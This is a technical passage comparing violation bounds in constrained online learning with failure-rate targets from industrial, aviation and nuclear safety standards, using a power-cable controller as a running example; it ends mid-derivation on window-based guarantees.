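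*Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints* (Yu, Neely and Wei, 2017) proves a violation bound of order √T·log T·log(1/δ) and a regret bound of order √T·log T·log^1.5(1/δ). Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, so both hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The algorithm's settings do not depend on δ.

Their algorithm weights each constraint by a multiplier, which they call a virtual queue. When a queue is long, the safety margin makes it shrink on average over the next √T or so rounds. Very long queues are therefore exponentially unlikely, which gives rise to the logarithm.

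In *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, also from June 2026, Yu and colleagues remove the need for a safety margin. In each round they subtract a small correction from the queue, which keeps the queue stable while the corrections add up to little. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is of order √T and violation is of order √T·log(T/δ), apart from smaller terms. Unlike the 2017 algorithm, theirs needs δ as an input.

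All three results bound only the net violation, so slack can still offset violations in the runs they cover.

### Many copies of one system

Suppose a company deploys 10,000 copies of a controller, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing throughout its run. On average ten copies fail, but the average does not show whether they fail separately or together.

If the runs are independent, there is about a 97.5% chance that between 4 and 17 of the 10,000 copies fail. An operator can find the failed copies by comparing them with the rest, then replace them. If all copies receive the same data and use the same random numbers, they make the same choices, so there is a 99.9% chance that none fails and a 0.1% chance that all fail. If all fail, the operator has no working copy to compare with or switch to.

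Shared randomness also weakens testing. A thousand independent test runs have a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs in one run in 1,000. If all thousand runs use the same data and random numbers, they amount to a single test, and the chance of missing the failure rises to 99.9%. Similarly, if a company trains one controller and copies it, an unlucky start in training affects every copy.

Pooling data during use can make failure less likely. If the copies act in turn and each learns from all the others' rounds, they form a single learner with 10 billion rounds. A bound on expected cumulative violation with C = M = 1 then limits the probability of complete failure to 1 in 100,000, though a failure would still affect every copy.

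Copies of a controller can also violate their constraints at the same time when nothing is random and the bound holds in every run. For example, 10,000 cables in one region may each have a controller that projects onto past constraints and keeps its own total violation below 10 megawatt-seconds. A heatwave lowers the limit of every cable, so all of them may still overload on the same evening.

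## How does a vanishing average compare with the failure rates that safety engineering demands?

Over any realistic lifetime, the average that an O(√T) bound guarantees is far above those rates. If a learner makes one decision an hour and has a bound with C = M, the guaranteed average takes about a million years to fall below the loosest hourly target in the main international standard, and 114 trillion years to fall below the aviation limit on catastrophic failures. These times are calculated from the bound, and the learner's real failure rate may be much lower.

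### The targets

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a machine before it injures someone. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest.

The standard measures failure in two ways, depending on how often a system has to act. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a system as low-demand if it has to act at most once a year. The target for such a system, for example a relay that trips during rare faults, is a probability of failing when needed. A system that acts more often, or continuously like the cable's controller, has a target in dangerous failures per hour. PR electronics, a maker of industrial electronics, lists the bands on a poster:

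| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^(−6) to 10^(−5) | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 10^(−7) to 10^(−6) | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 10^(−8) to 10^(−7) | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 10^(−9) to 10^(−8) | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

Both columns are averages. Green (2016), in *Proof Testing*, labels the probability per demand as an average, and Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* defines the hourly figure as one. The hourly limit covers the whole chain of parts, so the failure rates of the sensor, controller and switch must add up to less than the limit. The current edition of the standard dates from 2010, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the next.

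For large aircraft in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets limits that depend on how bad the outcome would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these upper limits on the average probability per flight hour:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 10^(−3) |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10^(−5) |
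| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10^(−7) |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10^(−9) |

The limits are given as orders of magnitude, and a calculated value up to three times the last limit can still pass. If all aircraft of one type together fly 60 million hours, a limit of 10^(−9) per flight hour means 0.06 expected occurrences of each catastrophic condition. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that condition is.

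The figure of 10^(−9) comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all system failures together should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10^(−9) per hour. The FAA adopted this approach in 1982. It warns that the numbers are not goals for the accident rate, and that a calculated 10^(−9) is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

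Nuclear regulators usually express risk per year. In its 2026 consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls an individual's risk of dying from a radiation accident unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year, or about 10^(−8) per hour. Under the draft, inspectors do not seek further improvements below 1 in a million per year.

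The draft also sets limits by the size of the accident. Accidents that could give someone outside the site a dose of 1 to 10 millisieverts should happen less than once in ten years, those with 10 to 100 millisieverts less than once in 100 years, and so on. An accident ten times larger has to be ten times rarer. A bound on cumulative violation works the same way, since it permits a tenth as many violations if each is ten times larger. The FAA's limit, by contrast, falls by a factor of 100 with each step in severity.

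### How long the bound takes to reach a target

To convert the bound into an hourly rate, measure violations in units of M, so that a full violation counts as 1. A learner that makes n decisions an hour has made nH decisions after H hours. The bound then permits at most C√(nH) full violations, which is an average of C√(n/H) per hour. This falls below a target rate λ once

H > C²·n/λ².

Because λ enters as a square, a target ten times stricter takes a hundred times as long. For C = 1:

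| Target | Failures per hour | Wait at one decision an hour | Wait at one decision a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^(−5) | 1.1 million years | 4.1 billion years |
| SIL 2 | 10^(−6) | 114 million years | 411 billion years |
| SIL 3 | 10^(−7) | 11 billion years | 41 trillion years |
| SIL 4 | 10^(−8) | 1.1 trillion years | 4,100 trillion years |
| Aviation, catastrophic | 10^(−9) | 114 trillion years | 411,000 trillion years |

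Over ten years at one decision an hour, the bound permits 296 full violations. A failure rate of 10^(−5) per hour gives 0.9 expected failures over the same period.

For a million rounds, the bound limits the average violation to 0.001 per round. The cable's controller acts every second, so an average of 0.001 is equivalent to 3.6 full violations an hour, or 360,000 times the hourly SIL 1 limit. The average can look safe because it resembles the target for a low-demand SIL 2 or SIL 3 system, but that target applies to each demand, not each second.

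More decisions per hour lengthen the wait because the violation budget grows with every round. Over ten years, a learner that decides every second may have about 17,800 full violations, compared with 296 for one that decides every hour. Each violation lasts one second instead of an hour, so the cable would be overloaded for a total of 4.9 hours instead of 296. Frequent decisions are therefore worse if each new overload is dangerous in itself, but better if the danger comes from the total time overloaded.

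For a low-demand system, a round would be one demand. The guaranteed probability of failure falls below p after C²/p² demands. With C = 1, SIL 1 takes 100 demands, or a century at one demand a year, and SIL 4 takes 100 million demands.

The published constants make the wait longer still. With M = GD and one decision an hour, Sinha and Vaze's 2024 theorem takes about 21 billion years to reach the SIL 1 limit. Bounds with smaller exponents do much better. The next table sets all constants to 1 and again assumes one decision an hour:

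| Bound on the total | Wait for 10^(−5) per hour | Wait for 10^(−9) per hour |
|---|---|---|
| T^(3/4) | 11,000 trillion years | about 10^32 years |
| √T | 1.1 million years | 114 trillion years |
| T^(1/3) | 3,600 years | 3.6 billion years |
| ln T | 160 years | 2.7 million years |
| 1 (constant) | 11 years | 114,000 years |

With the published constant of 4, the T^(1/3) bound for actions made of two numbers takes about 29,000 years to reach 10^(−5).

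The last row applies to the single-cable learner that projects onto all past constraints, because its overloads never add up to more than one full violation. Even with this guarantee, the bound on the average violation takes 114,000 years to fall to the aviation limit of 10^(−9) per hour. One failure during the life of one machine is a rate far above that limit. The target limits the probability that the machine fails at all to about 1 in 11,000 over ten years. A bound that permits one full violation cannot show that the probability is this low, although it may be.

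### What the comparison leaves out

A failure rate in engineering is an estimate of what will happen, whereas a violation bound is an upper limit. Comparing the two shows only that the theorem cannot replace such an estimate.

Most violations may also be harmless. If each full violation causes a dangerous failure with probability q, the expected number of failures is q times the number of violations, and the wait is multiplied by q². With q = 1/1,000 and one decision an hour, the bound reaches the SIL 1 limit after 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, but reaches the aviation limit only after 114 million years.

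This correction fails if q is larger at times when violations are more likely, as on the cable's hot evenings. Aircraft designers face the same problem when they multiply the probability of a system failure by the probability of bad weather. The FAA asks them to ensure that the two are independent or to account for the connection. They should usually set the probability to 1 for conditions they expect the aircraft to meet, such as landing in very poor visibility. By the same reasoning, an engineer assessing the cable would assume that the hot evening will come.

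The failure rate also depends on how overloads are counted. If a burst of 17,800 consecutive overloads counts as one dangerous failure, the bound permits anywhere from one failure to thousands of separate ones over ten years. One failure in ten years is about 1.1 × 10^(−5) per hour, close to the SIL 1 limit.

A large fleet can shorten the wait. If 10,000 controllers act in turn and learn as one system, their total violations stay within one bound. At one decision per controller per hour, the average for each controller falls below 10^(−5) per hour after 114 years, compared with 1.1 million years for a controller learning alone. With a million controllers, it takes about 14 months. The average doesn't show how the violations are divided among the controllers, so one controller could account for nearly all of them.

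The √T bound allows fewer failures than any constant failure rate once T passes the point where the two cross. At 10 billion hours, long after any machine has worn out, the bound with C = n = 1 and a constant rate of 10^(−5) per hour both allow 100,000 failures. At 40 billion hours, the bound allows 200,000 and the constant rate 400,000.

A learner's violation also may not count as a failure in the engineering sense. The FAA defines a failure as an event after which a part no longer works as intended, and treats design mistakes separately. A learner that overloads the cable while adapting to a new limit is working as its designers intended. For complex software, the FAA relies on development assurance, which consists of planned checks of the requirements, design and code that become stricter as the possible harm increases. A certifier might therefore ask why the design permits the violation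 before asking how often it happens.

### Equal averages with different meanings

A violation bound and a failure rate can give the same average but describe very different risks. Suppose a part fails independently in each round with probability 0.001. Over a million rounds, it has about 1,000 failures, as many as the bound permits when C = M = 1.

In this model, the probability that two particular neighbouring rounds both fail is one in a million, so we expect about one such pair in the whole run. Three failures in a row occur in only about one run in 1,000. The longest streak of failures is therefore usually one or two rounds, although the bound permits a streak of 1,000.

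Failures that are close together but not consecutive are limited in a similar way. If we divide the million rounds into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds, the average block has one failure and the worst block usually has five or six. The cable would then have five or six separate one-second overloads in the worst 17 minutes of a 12-day run. It can cool down between them, but it may not survive 17 minutes of continuous overload.

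An engineer can infer from an average failure rate how failures are spread over time only if there is reason to believe that the rate is roughly constant and that one failure does not make the next more likely. The proof of a violation bound uses neither assumption, because it has to cover an adversary who can choose every constraint.

Engineers work to make the first assumption true. Many parts fail more often when they are new, because of manufacturing defects, and again when they are old. The FAA tells designers to use the rate from the period in between and to work out when to replace parts that wear out. A learner that starts slowly has something like the high early failure rate of new parts, and practice before use could remove it. But a restart or a sudden drop in the limit could bring the high rate back years later, so age alone is a poor guide to when a learner is safe.

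### Combining independent failures

Nobody can test one aircraft for a billion hours. Designers reach 10^(−9) per flight hour mainly by making sure that a catastrophe requires several independent failures, whose probabilities multiply. In an example from the FAA, a backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed, and the part it backs up fails once per million flight hours. The probability of losing both is therefore about 10^(−9) per flight hour.

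The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. The FAA therefore counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are independent. Its list of possible shared causes includes fires, power loss, maintenance errors, design errors and sensors that feed several systems.

Suppose a full overload would destroy the cable unless a separate breaker cuts the power. If the controller and the breaker read the same thermometer, a thermometer fault can cause the overload and stop the breaker from reacting. Under the aviation rule, this would be a single failure, and a catastrophic one would be unacceptable however rare it was. A second copy of the learner would not be a valid backup either if it learned from the same data and made the same mistakes.

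The rule against single failures also means that a better violation bound cannot by itself make a learner acceptable. If one wrong action by the learner could cause a catastrophe, the designer has to add an independent safeguard, even if the bound permits only one violation in a thousand years. The FAA makes exceptions for failures that any experienced person would agree will not happen, but it does not let designers use probabilities to argue that a failure is one of these.

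### Hidden failures between tests

A breaker can fail without anyone noticing, because it does nothing until an overload occurs. Engineers find such hidden failures by testing the breaker at regular intervals. If it fails at a rate of λ per hour, the probability that it has failed t hours after a test is

1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt.

With a test every τ hours, this probability rises from zero to about λτ just before the next test, which is twice its average of λτ/2.

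Suppose the breaker develops a hidden fault at a rate of 2 per million hours and is tested once a year. Its probability of being faulty averages about 0.9% over the year, which is within the SIL 2 band. But the probability is above 1%, in the SIL 1 band, for the last 43% of the year, and reaches about 1.75% just before the test.

The date of the test therefore matters to the operator, even though it doesn't change the yearly average. If the hottest evening comes in late July, the breaker's chance of being faulty that evening is 1.6% with a test on 1 September and about 0.3% with a test on 1 June.

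A burst of violations by the learner can be safer than the same number spread over time. At one decision an hour, the bound permits 296 full violations in ten years. If they are evenly spaced, the breaker has to act every 12 days. If the breaker develops a hidden fault, an overload then almost always occurs before the next yearly test, and the chance of losing the cable within ten years is about 16%. If all 296 violations come in one burst at a random time, the cable burns only if the breaker is already faulty or fails during those 296 hours, which has a chance of about 0.9%. Frequent violations also turn the breaker from a low-demand system into a high-demand one, because it has to act about 30 times a year.

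A burst is safer here only because the breaker can protect the cable throughout the burst. If the breaker could act only a few times before overheating, or if operators switched it off after repeated trips, a burst could be the more dangerous pattern.

### The 1 in 1,000 rule

In 2024 the FAA added a limit on hidden failures themselves, in addition to the limit on the final catastrophe. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since 26 September 2024, explains that accidents and incidents had occurred partly because design standards did too little to control hidden failures. The new limit applies when two failures together cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer has to show that

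- making the system tolerate more faults is impractical;
- once one hidden failure is present, the average probability that further failures complete the catastrophe is on the order of 10^(−5) per flight hour or less;
- the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with each further failure add up to at most 1 in 1,000.

The older limit of 10^(−9) still applies. All four pairs in the next table meet it, but the new rule excludes two of them:

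| Probability of the hidden failure | Rate of the second failure per flight hour | Does the new rule permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10^(−8) | No, the hidden failure is too likely |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^(−6) | Yes, if more fault tolerance is impractical |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^(−5) | Yes, if more fault tolerance is impractical |
| 1 in a million | 10^(−3) | No, the remaining protection is too weak |

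In the last row, one aircraft in a million is flying with a hidden fault and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe every hour. The other aircraft are almost perfectly safe, so the average is still 10^(−9). The rule protects the people on the faulty aircraft, whose risk doesn't show up in the average.

In the FAA's worked example, the probability of a hidden failure is λτ, the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks. This is the peak probability, reached just before a check, rather than the average, λτ/2. To keep the peak at or below 1 in 1,000, a part that fails once per million hours needs a check at least every 1,000 hours.

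The FAA first proposed a limit of 1 in 1,000 for a much wider class of hidden failures, including those that are dangerous only in combination with several other failures. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply no matter how many other failures also had to occur. Regulators in Brazil and Canada asked for the same wording as the European rule. In the final version, the limit is mandatory only for the two-failure catastrophes. For other significant hidden failures, designers have to eliminate them where practical and otherwise limit how long they stay hidden. Meeting the 1 in 1,000 limit is one accepted way to show this.

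A comparable rule for the cable would limit both the chance that the breaker is faulty and how often the controller overloads the cable while the breaker is faulty. A violation bound sets neither limit, so the controller can make all the overloads the bound permits in the months when the breaker does not work.

### Risk in one phase of a flight

Some failures are dangerous only during a particular part of a flight, such as landing. If an engineer divided the probability of such a failure by the length of the whole flight, the same landing would look safer on a longer flight.

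If a failure condition matters only in certain phases of flight, the FAA requires it to meet the limit in those phases and does not allow averaging over the whole flight. The designer calculates the probability per flight and divides it by one hour, however long the flight is.

Suppose a landing system fails catastrophically in 5 of every billion landings and the average flight takes five hours. Averaged over the flight, the failure rate is 10^(−9) per hour, which would meet the limit. By the FAA's method it is 5 × 10^(−9), which is too high even with the factor-of-three allowance.

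If the cable's limit matters only on hot evenings, dividing the violation total by T lets a year of harmless nights lower the average without making any evening safer. An engineer following the FAA's approach would avoid this by dividing the violations on hot evenings by the number of hot evenings. The bound does little to limit the resulting average, since all the violations may fall on those evenings.

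### Short periods of high risk

Some periods of higher risk are unavoidable. Operators of a nuclear plant may have to disconnect a safety system for maintenance, or open an old waste store to make it safe. British law requires them to reduce risk to as low a level as is reasonably practicable, which in practice means adopting a further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

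A short period of high risk adds little to a yearly average, but inspectors generally do not accept its brevity alone as justification. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, guidance from October 2025, rules out such justifications and calls for operators to monitor the plant and check that their assumptions still hold.

Under principle RF.2 of the 2026 draft principles, an operator has to assess and justify each period of heightened risk explicitly. The justification should not rely only on the period's short duration, on numerical estimates, or on averaging the risk over a longer period. ONR also does not want operators to change how often they do something simply to lower the yearly figure.

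ONR accepts that the risk may exceed the usual yearly level for a limited time, provided that the operator has suitable controls, a way to recover if something goes wrong and, where needed, stronger emergency arrangements. The draft suggests using computer models to estimate the risk from moment to moment as the state of the plant changes. It also warns inspectors about operators who repeatedly extend a supposedly short period because the work is late.

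A violation bound alone would be a weak argument under this principle. An operator who defended a 17-minute overload by pointing out that the average over 12 days was only 0.001 would be relying on averaging over a longer period. The operator would need to explain why the overload was necessary, who was at risk during it and how the controller would have stopped if the cable had begun to fail.

### Error budgets

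Availability targets for online services have a similar problem. A target of 99.9% per month allows a service to be down for 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Engineers call this allowance the error budget. The monthly figure is the same whether the downtime is a single 43-minute outage or many one-second interruptions that add up to 43 minutes.

The longest outage a target permits depends on the period over which it is measured. A target of 99.9% per year would permit a single outage of almost nine hours. Even the monthly target permits 86 minutes in a row if the outage covers the last 43 minutes of one month and the first 43 of the next. Measuring over a rolling 30-day window keeps the limit at 43 minutes.

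If the error budget resets each month, a service that has worked perfectly for ten years is still allowed only 43 minutes of downtime in the next month. Under an anytime violation bound, unused budget carries over.

Since 43 minutes can be too long for users to wait, engineers also watch how quickly a service uses its budget. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the error rate that would use up the budget exactly at the end of the month. During a complete outage, the burn rate is 1,000.

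For example, an alarm could go off whenever a service has used 2% of its monthly budget within an hour. A complete outage would trigger it after 52 seconds. If 1% of requests fail, the burn rate is 10 and the budget lasts three days, but the service uses only 1.4% of it per hour, so this alarm does not go off. A second alarm, set to trigger when the service has used 5% of the budget within six hours, would go off after about three and a half hours.

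The cable's operator could do the same with a budget of 1,000 full violations over a million seconds. An alarm set to sound when 2% of the budget is used up within an hour would go off after 20 seconds of full overload. The bound would still permit another 980 seconds of full overload, so the alarm protects the cable only if a person or an independent breaker can take over from the controller in time.

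## Which stronger guarantees limit when violations can fall?

A cumulative bound permits long bursts of violations. Limiting the violation in each round, the violation over each stretch of consecutive rounds, or the number of violations of each size can rule out these bursts. Most such guarantees require a constraint that stays fixed or changes slowly.

If the constraint can change arbitrarily, a learner with sublinear regret cannot rule out a nearly full violation in a single round. Suppose the cable's limit stays at 10 megawatts for a long time and every extra megawatt lowers the loss by 1. To keep its regret sublinear, the controller has to send nearly 10 megawatts in most seconds. If the limit then falls to zero in one of those seconds, the overload is nearly 10 megawatts. The controller could avoid this only by sending much less power all along, which would make its regret grow in proportion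 to T.

### Slow movement

Suppose the violation starts at zero and rises by at most s per round. One round before it reaches a peak of h, it must be at least h − s, two rounds before at least h − 2s, and so on. These rounds add up to at least h²/(2s), the area of a triangle with height h and base h/s. The peak therefore satisfies

h ≤ √(2s·V_T).

The violation may fall at any speed, since the argument uses only the rise.

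With a fixed constraint of slope G and an action that moves by at most D/√T per round, s is GD/√T. The table sets M = GD and all constants to 1:

| Bound on the total | Highest peak for T = 1 million | Highest peak for T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| M·√T | M (no limit) | M (no limit) |
| M·T^(1/3) | 0.45·M | 0.30·M |
| M | 0.045·M | 0.014·M |

Under a √T bound on cumulative violation, the powers of T cancel, so the peak violation does not shrink as the horizon grows. With a constant bound, the peak is of order T^(−1/4).

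Slow movement also shortens the worst burst under a √T bound, because the build-up uses part of the violation budget. In a run of a million rounds, the violation takes 1,000 rounds to rise to M and uses 500·M of the budget on the way, so at most 500 full violations can follow. The warning time may matter more to the operator. The load on the cable rises by at most 0.01 megawatts per second, so an alarm at 1 megawatt of overload leaves at least 15 minutes before the overload reaches 10 megawatts.

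The argument fails if the constraint can change by any amount between rounds. If the cable's limit drops from 8 megawatts to 2, the violation can jump by 6 megawatts in one second without any change in the load. The argument still works if the constraint value at every action changes by at most δ per round, because s is then GD/√T + δ.

For such constraints, Liu and colleagues prove a violation bound of order √(Tδ) + Tδ in their 2026 paper on multipliers. If the bound's constants are 1 and there are a million rounds, a drift of M/1,000,000 per round limits total violation to about 2·M and peak violation to 0.06·M. A drift of M/10,000 raises these limits to 110·M and 0.49·M, and at M/1,000 there is no useful limit on the peak. This calculation requires that slack in some rounds not cancel violation in others when the total is computed.

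A learner that sees the whole constraint function can limit each violation after the first without a bound on the total. It projects its next action onto the set of actions that satisfy the constraint it has just seen, so the next violation is at most δ, the most the constraint can tighten in one round. For example, if a cable's limit never falls by more than 0.01 megawatts per second, the overload never exceeds 0.01 megawatts after the first second.

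This per-round guarantee would still allow a large total violation. If C is 10 megawatts, a constant overload of 0.01 megawatts over a million seconds uses up the entire √T budget.

### Squared sums and a limit on each step

A bound on the sum of squared violations improves little on this argument. A violation that rises by at most s per round to a peak of h adds at least h³/(3s) to the sum. If the sum is at most of order √T and s is of order 1/√T, we again get only a constant bound on h.

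Yuan and Lamperski prove a sublinear bound on the sum of squared violations. They also show that their algorithm's violation in every round is at most of order T^(−1/6), which is about 0.1 for a million rounds, ignoring the constant factor. This result requires a single fixed constraint whose slope changes gradually, a large enough T, and a first action that satisfies the constraint or violates it by at most the same order.

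The proof compares two effects in each round. The step that lowers the loss can raise the constraint value by at most about G²η, where the step size η is of order 1/√T. The correction towards the safe set lowers the constraint value by at least v·q²/(2σ), where v is the current violation, q is the slope of the constraint at the current action and σ is a constant of the algorithm.

The slope cannot be too small. Some safe action lies within a distance R, and a convex function that falls from v to zero over that distance has a slope of at least v/R where it starts. The correction is therefore at least v³/(2σR²). It outweighs the loss step once v reaches

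(2σR²G²η)^(1/3),

which is of order T^(−1/6), so the violation can't rise much further.

This correction, which grows with the violation, is what the algorithm adds to slow movement. The proof does not use the bound on squares.

The exponent of one sixth allows for constraints that are almost flat near the boundary. If the slope there is at least some fixed amount, the correction is proportional to v and the bound tightens to order 1/√T. For the cable with a constant limit of 5 megawatts and a run of a million seconds, the general formula gives a bound of about 0.3 megawatts, while the overload calculated earlier is about 0.6 kilowatts.

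A limit on each step still permits long runs of smaller violations. With all constants set to 1, the bound on the sum of squared violations allows 100,000 violations of size 0.1·M in a million rounds. The cable could therefore carry 1 megawatt too much for 28 hours in a row.

Yuan and Lamperski replace several constraints with one smooth function that is larger than each of them. With m constraints, this function exceeds the largest by up to ln m, so the learner has to stay further from points where several constraint boundaries meet.

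A stronger limit is possible for smooth constraints. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2025) describes a 2023 algorithm by Pavel Kolev and colleagues that keeps the violation in round t at order 1/√t, but in every round the algorithm has to project onto a region with flat sides.

### Limits on the number of violations of every size

Dann and colleagues propose a guarantee called Uniform-PAC, which limits how many mistakes larger than ε an algorithm can make in an endless run. With probability at least 1 − δ, that number must stay below a polynomial in 1/ε and log(1/δ), for all ε at once. (From here on, δ is a failure probability.) An ordinary PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee covers only one value of ε. Many algorithms with such a guarantee stop learning once they reach that accuracy, so they can keep making mistakes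 of size ε/2 forever.

Suppose that, for every ε > 0, at most M²/ε² rounds have a violation larger than ε. Then at most one full violation and at most 100 violations of size M/10 can ever occur. A √T bound with C = M allows 10,000 violations of size M/10 in a million rounds.

Limiting the counts also limits bursts. In any set of rounds, the k-th largest violation is at most M/√k, so any W rounds together have a violation of at most

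M·(1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√W) ≤ 2M√W.

For 1,000 rounds anywhere in the run, this is about 63·M. However, the counts don't determine when the violations occur, so the single full violation could come in the first round or after a trillion safe ones.

*A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to constraints in reinforcement learning. Its algorithm uses multipliers, which can cause the endless swings around the limit described earlier. To damp the swings, it penalizes large multipliers and rewards keeping the choice of actions random. It gradually weakens the penalty and the reward so that the policy (the rule for choosing actions) can approach the best safe one.

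The guarantee is weak in practice. Its bound on the number of episodes with a violation above ε is of order ε^(−7), which is 10 million for ε = 0.1, ignoring other factors. The bound also grows with the 25th power of the number of steps in an episode. Regret and cumulative violation are of order K^(6/7) over K episodes. The guarantee assumes that some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin. It covers a policy's expected result, so a single episode can still turn out badly by chance.

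In their simulation of a small problem, the algorithm converged to the best safe policy, while the others failed to converge or kept oscillating.

The learner that projects onto all past constraints has the same kind of guarantee when actions consist of two numbers. Its count is only of order ε^(−3/2), and the guarantee holds with certainty.

### Limits that tighten over time

A large mistake late in a run is especially serious if the operator has come to trust the system. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits the mistake in each round t by a function that shrinks as t grows. The uniform last-iterate guarantee requires this limit to hold in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The fastest achievable rate is 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors.

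If the same limit holds for violations, so that v_t ≤ C/√t, violations of the full size M can occur only in the first (C/M)² rounds. This guarantee confines large violations to the start, while an anytime bound on the total allows longer bursts in later rounds. A designer could then run the system where violations do little harm before deploying it.

Successive elimination, a bandit method that permanently drops an option once it looks clearly worse than another, satisfies the guarantee. The learner tries the remaining options equally often, so by round t it has tried each of them at least t/K times, where K is the number of options. The uncertainty about each remaining option's average is of order √(K·log(Kt/δ)/t), and an option that is worse by several times this amount has almost certainly been dropped by round t.

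With ten options and δ = 0.01, the formula gives, up to a constant factor, 0.37 after 1,000 rounds, 0.014 after a million and 0.0016 after 100 million.

#### Repeated exploration

Standard UCB cannot satisfy the guarantee, because it returns to bad options forever. In one version, the bonus at round t for an option with n trials is √(ln(2t²/δ)/n). While the learner does not choose an option, n stays the same but t grows, so the bonus eventually becomes large enough that the option looks best again.

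Suppose one option is worse than the best by 0.5, and every trial returns exactly the option's average. With δ = 0.01 and ignoring the best option's own bonus, the learner tries the worse option about 132 times in the first million rounds. Every tenfold increase in the length of the run adds about 18 trials, so these mistakes become rarer, but each one is still worse than the best option by 0.5.

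Dann and colleagues avoid this with a bonus that depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of n and does not grow with t. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far averages stray from their true values, implies that such a bonus can cover the uncertainty at all times. The double logarithm grows very slowly, from about 2.6 after a million trials to 3.3 after a trillion. Once the learner has tried a worse option often enough, the bonus can no longer make it look best.

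Even so, the last trials of the worse option can come late, because they happen only after the better option's own bonus has almost vanished. Liu and colleagues construct problems in which a bandit algorithm with this type of bonus makes a mistake of order at least t^(−1/4) in a late round t. At a million rounds, t^(−1/4) is about 0.03, while 1/√t is 0.001. The algorithm satisfies Uniform-PAC despite such mistakes, so the uniform last-iterate guarantee is strictly stronger than Uniform-PAC.

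For reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues achieve order 1/√t by eliminating whole policies. The method is impractical because the algorithm has to go through every deterministic policy, and with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps per episode there are 2^50 of them, about a quadrillion.

#### The conflict with expected regret

A learner that stops exploring has a small chance of being wrong forever. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can both limit the number of mistakes larger than a small ε with high probability and keep its expected regret sublinear at every horizon. The uniform last-iterate guarantee implies such a limit, so it also conflicts with sublinear expected regret at every horizon.

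Suppose option A succeeds in 60% of trials and option B in 50%, and the learner tries B only finitely often. In a second problem, A is unchanged and B succeeds in 70% of trials, but B's first trials could by chance give the same results as in the first problem. The learner would then abandon B there too, and lose 0.1 per round on average for the rest of the run. The probability of this may be small, but it does not shrink as the run gets longer, so the expected regret is linear in T.

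#### From rewards to constraints

These bandit results concern lost reward, but elimination also works for constraints. Suppose each option has a fixed average constraint value, which the learner can estimate only from noisy trials. The learner drops an option once its estimate is clearly above zero. With high probability, the average violation of any option still in use then shrinks like 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors.

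When only violations count, the conflict with expected totals largely disappears. If an unsafe option looks safe at first, the learner keeps using it and so collects evidence that it is unsafe. Dropping a safe option by mistake causes no violation as long as another safe option remains.

The conflict returns if the learner must also keep its expected regret sublinear at every horizon, because it must then keep trying any option that might be both safe and better than the one in use. If such an option is actually unsafe, the trials keep causing violations. The designer therefore has to accept either rare violations forever or a small chance that the learner permanently misses the best safe option.

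A learner that sees the whole constraint function after each round does not face this choice. But elimination also assumes that the averages never change, and an option that was safe all winter may overload the cable in July.

### Limits on every window

A window guarantee can cover changing constraints. Suppose that the violation within every interval I is at most C√|I|, where |I| is the number of rounds in it. A run of L full violations is itself an interval, so M·L ≤ C√L and therefore

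L ≤ (C/M)².

With C = M, full violations cannot occur in consecutive rounds, and with C = 10·M, they can occur in at most 100 consecutive rounds. These limits apply at any point, no matter how many rounds without violations came before. With C = M, any 1,000 rounds contain at most 31 full violations, although a million rounds can still contain 1,000.

Such guarantees are well established for regret. Francesco Orabona's textbook, *Online Learning* (2019), defines strongly adaptive regret, which Amit Daniely and colleagues introduced in 2015. For each window length τ, it is the largest regret over any τ consecutive rounds. An algorithm is strongly adaptive if this regret stays within logarithmic factors of the best possible regret for that length, typically of order √τ.

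The older form of adaptive regret is the maximum regret over windows of any length. In the worst case it is at least of order √T, so a bound on it gives no information about windows of √T rounds or fewer.

Strongly adaptive algorithms combine several learners. They often start copies of one learner at different times and give more weight to those that have done well recently. A copy that started after the last change has no older data to unlearn.

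A designer can turn this guarantee into one for violations by adding a penalty of λ·v_t to the loss. Compare the learner with an action that satisfies the constraints throughout an interval I. Strong adaptivity limits the extra loss plus λ times the violation to about λGD√|I|, ignoring logarithms. The learner's loss can be lower than that of the safe action, but by at most GD·|I|. Dividing by λ gives

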